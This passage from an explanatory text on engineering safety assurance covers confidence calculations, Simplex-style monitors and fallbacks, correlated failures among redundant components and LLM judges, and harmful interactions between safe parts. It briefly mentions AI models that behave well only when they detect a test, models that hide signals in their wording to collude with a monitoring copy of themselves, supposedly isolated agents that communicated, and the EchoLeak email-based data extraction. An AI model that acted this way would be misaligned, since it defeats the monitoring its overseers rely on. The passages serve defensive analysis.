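Some doubts can't be expressed as a failure rate. The list of hazards may be incomplete, the simulator unrealistic or a data sheet wrong, and running more simulations won't measure how likely these problems are. Zheng and colleagues still list combining evidence as an open research challenge.

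An assurance case deals with such doubts in words. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes an influential method that Robin Bloomfield and Rushby developed. Each step of the argument should be deductive, meaning that a claim must be true if its supporting claims are. Each piece of evidence must pass a credibility threshold. The developer and outside critics also search for defeaters, specific reasons the argument might be wrong. "The simulated radar sometimes breaks its guarantee" would be a defeater for the 94.59% figure. The developer would have to disprove it, repair the argument, or show that the remaining risk is negligible.

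Some researchers also express an assessor's confidence in each claim as a probability, meaning a degree of belief rather than the share of runs in which a contract holds. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a seven-component part of an argument that an AI model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component. They expected such levels to be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future, and harder still for a complete safety case. They still recommended the exercise because looking for the numbers improved the argument.

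One branch of Barrett and colleagues' argument concerned taking a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and shut the system down within one more day. They put their confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying these figures gives 22%. The union bound gives zero, because the doubts about the three steps add up to more than 100%.

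### Whether confidence can be a number

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA. They made slight changes to the inventors' own examples to look for absurd results, and found some for nine of the techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had an example unsuitable for this test.

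In one test, Graydon and Holloway took an argument that covered 21 hazards and replaced the good evidence about one of them with clearly bad evidence. The system's safety score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed it. When they then described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed. In a test of another technique, lowering confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%.

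Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these techniques when deciding whether to put a critical system into service. They also warned that people can trust a number too much because it looks precise.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that their method avoids these absurdities because assessors calculate a score only after they have checked that the argument is logically sound and resolved the defeaters. An argument with clearly bad evidence about one hazard would fail at that stage and never get a score.

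Bloomfield and Rushby also changed how they calculate confidence. They previously multiplied the confidences or added up the doubts, which is the union bound. In a large argument, both methods give very low confidence in the top claim, whatever the argument's structure. They now choose the formula according to how the supporting claims relate to each other. The table shows their results for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

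| How the claims relate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nothing is known about their relation | Union bound | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply each confidence, given the earlier claims (here 90%, 89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each deals with a separate, equally important group of problems | Average | 85% |
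| They deal with the same problems and overlap completely | Highest confidence | 90% |
| They deal with the same problems independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of formula can therefore change the answer from 55% to 99.7%. The averaging formula needs the most care when every part of a system must work. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest it for arguments that divide a system into components. But if 80% is the probability that the claim about the brakes is true, the probability that all three claims are true can't exceed 80%, so the average of 85% is too high. The average makes sense only if each figure is instead the share of possible problems in that component that the evidence has ruled out.

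The logical check would catch a claim that is probably false, but it might pass one with 80% confidence. If nineteen other claims were at 99%, that one would lower the average only to 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend examining the individual figures, which would reveal the weak claim.

Adding evidence can also lower the resulting confidence. In one example, tests give 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an independent analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%. But the assessor is only 90% sure that the two methods are different enough, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from the tests alone.

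The two sides are closer on how to use the numbers. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the earlier version of the method, rules them out for overall decisions but recommends them for finding weak parts of an argument and comparing arguments. Graydon and Holloway objected mainly to using them in release decisions. They also proposed testing whether such numbers mean anything by checking whether different assessors reach the same figure, whether it stays stable when someone divides the same argument differently, and whether systems with low figures have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby replied with derivations and worked examples, so these questions remain open.

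## Counting on monitors and fallbacks

The calculations so far apply mainly to parts that must all work. A developer can also design a system so that if one part fails, another takes over and prevents harm. This is attractive for the braking system's camera model, whose accuracy nobody guarantees. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a monitor checks during operation whether a safety condition still holds, and when it doesn't, a simpler, better understood fallback takes over.

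### The Simplex design

The best-known form of runtime assurance is computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers safely on critical systems and update control software while a system was running. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering work, cites later uses in aircraft and spacecraft.

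*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting task. An engineer has a slow sorting program that has been proven correct and a fast one that is too complex to verify. The fast program can rearrange the items in a list but can't change, add or delete any. When it finishes, a small verified program checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or the fast program doesn't finish before a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct even when the fast program fails.

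Nobody can check a steering command in this way, because there is often no test for whether it was the right one. Sha's solution is an easier check of whether the simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe after the command. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one.

In a car, the design has four parts: a learned controller, a monitor, a switch and a fallback. The learned controller, which here includes the camera model, proposes a command. The monitor works out where the car could be by the next check if it carried out the command, and whether the fallback could still stop it safely from there. If so, the switch passes the command on to the throttle and brakes. Otherwise, it hands control to the fallback, which brakes fully. The learned controller gets control back once the car has a comfortable margin again, because without that margin control could flip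 back and forth many times a second.

The safety proof starts with the car in a state from which the fallback can stop it safely. At each check, either the proposed command leads to another such state or the fallback takes over and keeps the car in such states. The car therefore never leaves them. The proof requires no assumptions about the learned controller, so it would hold even if the controller produced random numbers.

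So the developer doesn't need to certify the learned controller in full. The developer still needs some evidence about it, because a car with a random controller would brake constantly and drivers behind might hit the car. The proof also covers only the hazards that the monitor checks for, so a monitor for obstacles ahead wouldn't stop the car from drifting into oncoming traffic.

Zheng and colleagues describe the design as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can be far more capable than the fallback, but it controls the car only while the safety conditions hold. They also describe shielding, a milder intervention that blocks or changes a single command, for example by capping the speed, and leaves the learned controller in charge.

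The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement without machine learning. Its normal flight controller is complex and works well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of states that the secondary controller can handle.

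### What the developer must prove instead

The burden of proof moves to the monitor, the fallback and the switch.

The monitor may raise false alarms, but it must always trigger before the car leaves the states from which the fallback can stop it. This is difficult if safety depends on something the car can't observe. Zheng and colleagues warn that not every verified property can be monitored during operation, and road grip is an example. A car can't directly measure how slippery the road is 30 metres ahead, so the monitor has to assume a level of grip.

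Zheng and colleagues also warn that a threshold chosen from test results isn't a formal guarantee. If tests show that the camera makes many errors when its reported confidence is below 0.7, then 0.7 is a sensible trigger for the fallback, but the tests don't prove that errors are rare above it.

The fallback must work from every state in which the monitor might hand over control, including difficult ones. A car in a sharp bend, for example, has less grip left for braking than one on a straight road.

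Sha lists three properties to prove about the switch and the computer it runs on. Faults in the learned controller must not be able to corrupt the simple components. A separation kernel can prevent this when they share a computer. The simple components must also run on time, and they must keep working despite all the faults that the analysis considers, such as the loss of one processor.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes two ways to find the switching point. Engineers can derive a formula in advance, which the car's computer can evaluate quickly. Or the computer can search for a proof of safety at each step, which gives the learned controller the most freedom but may take too long on a small processor.

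### The distance at which to switch

For a stationary obstacle, a formula is enough. Suppose a car travels at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), and full braking slows it by a = 8 m/s². Stopping takes v²/(2a), or 25 metres. If t = 0.5 seconds pass between the measurement and full braking, the car covers another 10 metres. If the sensor can overstate the distance by e = 2 metres, the monitor must allow for that too:

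d = v²/(2a) + vt + e = 25 + 10 + 2 = 37 metres

A monitor that switched at a reading of 25 metres would act far too late. The obstacle might be only 23 metres away. The brakes would then take effect with 13 metres left, and the car would hit it at about 50 km/h.

Even 37 metres is enough only if the car holds its speed during the half second, but the learned controller may still be accelerating. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² for the whole half second, the car reaches 21.5 m/s and the switching distance rises to 41.3 metres. The developer can use the larger distance or limit acceleration near obstacles. Grip makes a bigger difference. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the switching distance is 62 metres even if the car holds its speed during the half second.

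The formula also gives the car's maximum safe speed. If the sensor reliably detects low obstacles only within 20 metres, that speed is about 48 km/h on a dry road.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a driving simulator. Its monitor uses a conventional algorithm that groups laser reflections into objects. An earlier analysis established how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance, which gives the monitor a maximum safe speed.

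To test the monitor, Bansal and colleagues made a learned driving system ignore a parked obstacle. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the monitor and stopped in time in all ten runs with it. Ten runs without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, only that collisions happen in fewer than 26% of such runs, so the assurance comes mainly from the proof, which assumes that obstacles stand still and sensors never fail.

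The monitor also made the car less useful. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car finished only one run in ten, because the monitor kept stopping it for something that wasn't in its way.

### How far backup layers count

Often the developer can show only that a monitor catches most failures. The monitor then counts as one of several layers of protection, and the developer has to work out how much each layer adds.

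Suppose the car hits an obstacle only if two layers both miss it, and each layer misses 1 case in 100. If the misses are independent, both layers miss 1 case in 10,000. The correlation r measures how strongly the misses go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same cases. When each layer has the miss rate p, the joint rate is:

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

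With p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this gives 0.00109, or about 1 case in 920. Joint misses are then almost eleven times as common as they would be with no correlation, and even r = 0.01 about doubles them.

When every part must work, the union bound holds however the parts' failures are related, and it usually overstates the risk only slightly. For backup layers, the guarantee is much weaker if the correlation between their failures is unknown. The developer can then claim only that both layers together miss no more cases than the better one does alone, which here is 1 in 100.

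Reliability engineers often express the same problem with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that are common-cause failures, in which several parts fail for the same reason. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, notes that safety engineers estimate this share with a structured checklist. If one failure in ten has a common cause, the two layers both miss the same case at least 1 time in 1,000, even if every other kind of failure is eliminated.

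### Why separately built parts fail together

Some common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply, are easy to find on a circuit diagram. But parts can also fail together even if they share no hardware and their developers have never met. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985).

Imagine all the programs that different developers might write for the same task. Let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure rate of a typical program. On any one input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so over all inputs:

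P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, two programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose obstacle detectors miss nothing in nine cases out of ten, but in the remaining hard cases, such as rain at night, each misses one obstacle in ten. Each detector then misses 1 case in 100 overall. If two detectors miss independently within the hard cases, both miss 1 in 100 of those, or 1 in 1,000 of all cases. That is ten times the rate expected if their misses were independent across all cases, even though the correlation between their misses is only about 0.09.

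Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation figure could capture the whole problem. The table shows why.

| How the misses arise | One layer misses | Two layers both miss | Three layers all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Only in a hard tenth of cases | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 case in 1,100 defeats every layer, and the other misses are independent | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |

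The last two rows have almost the same correlation between any two layers, but a third layer makes the system ten times safer in one row and hardly any safer in the other. A developer who plans to add layers therefore needs to know whether some cases make every layer fail.

### Experiments with people and AI models

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the classic experiment on this question. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases.

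Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But several programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the task were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Of 69 attempts by various coding agents, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, whereas 115 would have been expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. For three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all of them instead of the smallest circle that contains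 them.

Ron and colleagues then let the programs vote in groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. This is weaker evidence for backups than it seems, because a single bad program had caused more than half of all the failures, and the other two members of a group can easily outvote it. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. The worst groups still failed 419 times, probably because at least two of their three members had made that mistake.

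Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on 224 smaller programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Average reliability rose from 88% for one program to 91% for a majority vote of five, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that gain. Asking the models to solve the problems in different ways made little difference. No combination was more reliable than the best model alone. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, where a developer most wants a backup.

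Most of these models were well behind the best ones of late 2026, but better models won't necessarily fail more independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

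Some of this agreement has less worrying explanations. One wrong option may be more plausible than the others, and a mistake in the answer key makes two good models appear to fail together. Still, if a monitor picks the same plausible wrong answer as the model it checks, it will let the error through.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. These figures are weaker evidence of shared faults, because even forecasters who make no mistakes can have correlated errors. If two perfect forecasters both give rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, both are off by 70 percentage points.

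*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, compares seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as intended. It considers seven conditions in which such techniques can fail and examines which techniques fail in the same ones. If they all failed in the same conditions, combining them would add no protection. For instance, a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could defeat every technique that relies on observing its behaviour. Such a comparison can reveal shared weaknesses, but it doesn't give the developer a value for r.

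### Measuring the dependence

A developer can instead run both layers on the same cases and count how often they fail together. By the formula for clean tests, the developer needs about 30,000 random cases in which the layers never fail together to show with 95% confidence that they do so in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases.

Concentrating on the cases that the first layer misses may take less work. Suppose the developer runs the camera model on recorded drives, collects 299 obstacles that it missed, and finds that the radar channel detected all of them. This shows with 95% confidence that the radar misses fewer than 1% of the obstacles that the camera misses. If the camera misses 1 in 100 obstacles, then fewer than 1 in 10,000 are missed by both, and the developer doesn't have to assume that the two channels fail independently. The recordings must represent the operating domain, and someone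 has to identify the missed obstacles without relying on the camera or the radar.

At aviation's level of reliability, such measurements become impossible. Two channels that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would fail together once in a billion hours if they were independent. Confirming each channel's rate takes about 95,000 hours of testing without a failure. Confirming the joint rate directly takes about 3 billion, so almost the whole claim would depend on an untestable assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify independence at such levels, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

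### Monitors that share the fault

A monitor gives little protection if it relies on the same source of information as the part it checks. If mud on the lens hides a pedestrian, a second network that uses the same image won't detect the pedestrian either, so the monitor needs its own sensor.

Bansal and colleagues prove a related rule for software. A monitor must not use the output of any program that the part it checks also depends on. If an early processing step removes a pedestrian from the image, a detector and a monitor that use the processed image will both miss the pedestrian.

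Bansal and colleagues do let the monitor use lane positions from the learned system, because lane and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's output. In the ten simulated runs with an obstacle in the next lane, the car finished seven when the monitor had lane positions and one when it didn't. But the same network calculates both lanes and obstacles from the same sensor data, so a fault early in the network could make it miss an obstacle and also misplace the lane. The monitor might then place the obstacle in the next lane and only ease off the throttle. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover such double failures, and their tests assumed that the lanes were correct. A developer who uses this design should measure how often the two errors coincide.

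Language models raise the same problem when one model checks another's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if every stage of software development uses the same model, later stages share the blind spots of earlier ones. Using several different models provides fewer independent checks than there are models. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes. The average of nine votes would be only as reliable as the average of two independent ones if the correlation between each pair were about 0.44.

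A model may also cooperate with a copy of itself that is supposed to monitor it, for example by hiding a signal in its choice of words. Developers can have another program paraphrase the text before the monitor reads it, or use a weaker model that they trust more as the monitor.

The usual remedy is diversity. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and showed that different development methods can make joint failures less likely. The benefit depends on whether the same cases are hard for the systems each method produces. Suppose a camera misses one obstacle in ten in the dark and a radar misses one narrow vehicle in ten. Suppose also that a tenth of all cases occur in the dark and a tenth involve narrow vehicles. If narrow vehicles are equally common in daylight and in the dark, both sensors miss 1 case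 in 10,000, the same rate as if their failures were independent. If narrow vehicles such as motorcycles are less common in the dark, joint misses are even rarer.

Sensors that work on different principles can still share a weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists clocks, calibration software, processors, power supplies and training data as possible common causes of failure. The survey also recommends that when sensors disagree, a machine respond according to the risk, for instance by restricting what it does, instead of always averaging the readings. If the radar detects a car 20 metres ahead and the camera detects one at 100 metres, the average of 60 metres is probably wrong, and acting on it might be fatal.

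### Monitors that react too late

A monitor can detect every hazard and still fail to prevent an accident if the response is too slow. In the 37-metre example, the whole response can take at most half a second. If it takes 0.7 seconds because the computer is busy, the car needs 4 more metres to stop than it has. In the worst case, it hits the obstacle at 8 m/s, or 29 km/h.

The developer must therefore use the longest possible delay, not the average. This delay starts at the measurement and includes the time until the next one. In Bansal and colleagues' simulator, the laser delivered readings twice a second, so a new obstacle could go unmeasured for up to half a second before the monitor started its calculation.

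*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends keeping urgent protection on the machine itself, so that it doesn't depend on a slow planning model or a network connection. A human supervisor can rarely replace this protection. If a supervisor takes two seconds to understand an alarm and react, a machine moving at 20 m/s travels 40 metres in that time, which is more than the switching distance.

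For software agents, the equivalent of stopping distance is the time before an action becomes irreversible. A monitor that reads an agent's log once a minute can't recall an email the agent has already sent. The developer can hold back emails, payments and deletions until the monitor has checked them, and let harmless actions through at once.

Switching earlier gives a slow monitor more time but causes more false alarms. One way to limit this drawback is to send the learned system information about the problem before taking control away from it. In a separate simulation, Bansal and colleagues' monitor passed the position of a missed obstacle to the car's planning program. In 29 of 39 runs, the car changed lanes early enough to finish its route without an emergency stop.

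### Fallbacks that cause harm

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that no fallback response, including stopping, is safe in every situation. A two-legged robot that suddenly stops moving may fall over. A robot carrying a person or a hot object has to put its load down safely before stopping. A car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a crash behind it.

Moving out of the way can be just as dangerous. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

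The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the accident for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The taxi was programmed to pull over after such a collision. Pulling over is often sensible because it clears the lane, but it is safe only if nobody is under or against the car. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a collision.

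The fallback relied on an assumption that nobody checked when it mattered, and on the same system that had just misjudged the collision. A fallback therefore needs a contract like any other component. The assumptions for pulling over would include a clear path and no person in contact with the car. If the car can't confirm them after a collision, it should stay where it is and call for help.

Developers can give a system several fallbacks to choose from according to the situation. A robot might stop, retreat slowly, lower its load or continue with less force. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that the machine must keep enough power in reserve to carry out whichever fallback it chooses. For example, a delivery robot that uses all its charge on a delivery can't then move off the road.

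Each additional fallback needs its own proof and gives the system another chance to choose the wrong one. If the only fallback is a full stop, it is easy to verify, but stopping is dangerous in some situations. Choosing among five fallbacks may depend on the kind of perception that the design was supposed to make less critical. The developer can limit this problem by basing the choice on a few things that simple sensors measure well, such as speed, tilt, load and contact, and by specifying which fallback to use when those readings are missing or contradictory.

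## Finding the cases where safe parts make an unsafe system

Monitors and fallbacks protect against dangers that the developer has already identified. The hardest dangers to identify are interactions in which parts that each meet their own requirements cause harm together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that this can happen with only three elements.

### A proof with three elements

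Spera describes an AI system by its capabilities, such as access to a database, and by rules for which capabilities together produce a new one. Let u₁ and u₂ be two capabilities and f a forbidden one, and suppose there is a single rule:

u₁ and u₂ together give f

An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't use the rule, so each agent is safe alone. Together they have both capabilities and can reach f, which completes the proof. The proof depends on the rule having two inputs. If every rule had one input, anything the pair could reach would follow from a single capability, and the agent with that capability could have reached it alone.

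To check larger systems, Spera uses a standard algorithm that calculates the closure, meaning everything the system can reach from its starting capabilities. Each rule has a counter for its missing inputs. The algorithm takes each available capability in turn and lowers the counter of every rule that needs it. When a counter reaches zero, the algorithm adds that rule's result to the available capabilities.

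Suppose a company runs two AI agents. Agent A has access to a database and a spreadsheet program, and agent B has an email account that can reach outsiders. There are three rules:

1. Database access gives customer records.
2. Customer records and a spreadsheet program give a customer list.
3. A customer list and an outside email account give a leak.

The table follows the algorithm for the two agents together.

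| Capability processed | Missing for rule 1 | Missing for rule 2 | Missing for rule 3 | New capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| Database access | 0 | 2 | 2 | Customer records |
| Spreadsheet program | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Outside email account | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Customer records | 0 | 0 | 1 | Customer list |
| Customer list | 0 | 0 | 0 | Leak |

Alone, agent A can get no further than the customer list, and agent B can get no further than its email account. The algorithm is fast because it processes each capability, and each input of each rule, at most once. Listing every dangerous combination in advance can take much longer. If a leak takes ten steps and either of two tools can perform each step, 1,024 different sets of ten tools are just enough to cause it.

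Some of the paper's further results are wrong, although the main theorem doesn't depend on them. Spera states that capabilities bring diminishing returns as an agent acquires more of them, but in the three-element example, u₂ adds only itself to an empty set and adds both itself and f to a set that already contains u₁. Spera also classes the problem of deciding whether a given unsafe set is minimal, meaning that removing any one member would make it safe, as computationally hard. But this takes only one run of the closure algorithm on the whole set and one more with each member removed in turn.

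To find out how common such rules are, Spera examined 900 records of tasks involving several software tools, taken from two public benchmarks. In 383 of them (42.6%), at least one step needed several earlier results at once. Most such steps are harmless, as when a travel assistant adds a flight price and a hotel price to get the cost of a trip. The figure therefore describes how tasks are structured, not how often combinations cause harm, and Spera doesn't claim that any real incident occurred. An automated rule identified many of the dependencies, and Spera plans to repeat the count on two other benchmarks.

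Spera grants that the mathematics is old. Security researchers have known for decades that permissions can allow more in combination than they do separately. The bolder claim, that better component design cannot fix the problem, holds only if the evidence about each agent is limited to what it can do alone. Agent B's contract could instead assume that its inputs contain no customer data. An engineer who combines the two contracts would then find the gap, because Agent A doesn't guarantee this.

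The company could then put a filter between the agents to remove customer data. Rushby describes the same arrangement for computers that handle secret information. Enforced separation ensures that nothing bypasses the filter, and the developer then has to show that the filter works. The theorem therefore rules out certifying agents by what each can do alone, but not by contract. Both approaches depend on someone writing down rule 3. If nobody does, the algorithm reports that the pair is safe.

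### Five causes of harmful interactions

Rushby's *Compositional Assurance* distinguishes interfaces that engineers overlook, such as the physical plant, from interfaces that nobody intended, such as shared resources. Dividing these interfaces more finely by cause gives a developer more places to look.

In Spera's theorem, safe parts make an unsafe system because their abilities combine. In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant. The assistant could read emails from strangers, search a company's internal files and show images from the web. Each ability was useful, but together they allowed an outsider to extract confidential data by sending an email, without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that it had affected no customers.

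Components can also make incompatible assumptions about each other. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* uses the term "cross-layer non-compositionality" for systems that fail this way even though engineers have verified every component. NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander to such a mismatch in December 1999. The sensors in its legs could give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface. Engineers knew this, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. Investigators concluded that the software most likely stored the signal, treated it as a landing when the craft was still 40 metres up, and shut down the engines.

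Two parts that need the same resource may each work well until they are combined. An Uber test car had two sets of radars on the same frequencies and two systems that could command the same brakes. The developers avoided the conflict by switching off the car's original emergency braking, which removed a protection that the car later needed.

Feedback through the environment requires no connection between the parts. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a set gap to the car ahead. Cars using it may exchange no messages, but when one brakes, the next car's sensor measures a shorter distance. For *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven models by having one car follow another, and found that all seven amplified disturbances. They confirmed the result with a row of cars of one model, in which a slowdown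 of about 10 km/h at the front grew to about 40 km/h further back, where the last car's system switched itself off.

AI agents that the developer has tested only one at a time can also act together. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other. A safety case that treats agents as separate therefore needs evidence that they are. Without that evidence, the developer has to assess what the agents can do as a group.

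### The accident in Tempe

Several of these causes combined in a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. Uber's experimental driving system was in control, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the impact from the car's data.

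| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
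| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at roughly 72 km/h. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. At 72 km/h, it covered that distance in just over two seconds, so a correct prediction within the first three seconds after detection would have been early enough.

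The path prediction failed because, in effect, it relied on stable labels that the classifier didn't provide. Each time the classification changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions when it predicted a new path, and without that history it often treated the object as stationary. If it had recently classified the object as a vehicle or bicycle, it could assume that the object would follow its lane, but it made no such assumption about unknown objects. The woman's successive positions led across the road, whatever label the system gave her.

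The system also did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her path from her measured speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, because false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the system would check the hazard, or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator. It would then brake as hard as it could only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

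Removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the collision. Braking force could build up only slowly, so the car would have lost about 15 km/h before impact. The more important failure occurred earlier, in the prediction.

The remaining protection was the operator, who was supposed to keep both hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down six seconds before the impact and didn't look up until about one second before it. Uber had reason to doubt that its operators would always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules, and it also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

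The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved the woman. According to Volvo and Uber, it couldn't run alongside Uber's system because the radars might misread each other's signals and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

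The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of operators, the woman's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. Leaving out pedestrians who cross mid-road was a defect in one function, so this was not purely a case of safe parts making an unsafe system. But the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

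Several of the repairs changed how parts worked together. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, worked with Volvo on a rule for which braking command takes priority, and had the software keep an object's position history when its label changed. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed for people crossing mid-road. When Uber simulated the accident with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

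### Fairness and privacy

For some properties, mathematicians can work out in advance what happens when two systems that have the property are combined.

*Fairness Under Composition* (Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento, 2018) studies a form of fairness in which people who are similar for the purpose of a task must have similar chances. It shows that systems that are fair on their own can be unfair together, for instance when they compete for the same advertising space.

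Suppose an employer's program bids to show a job advert to 80% of suitable candidates, whether or not they are new parents. A shop's program bids to show an advert for baby products to 50% of new parents and 10% of everyone else. Each is fair for its own purpose, because new parents are more likely to need baby products. If the two programs bid independently and the shop always outbids the employer, a suitable candidate who is a new parent has a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of seeing the job advert. Other suitable candidates have a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9).

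Neither company can find this problem by checking its own program. The website can solve it by tossing a coin for each visitor to decide which company may bid. All suitable candidates then have a 40% chance of seeing the job advert. But the shop reaches fewer parents, and the employer reaches fewer candidates overall.

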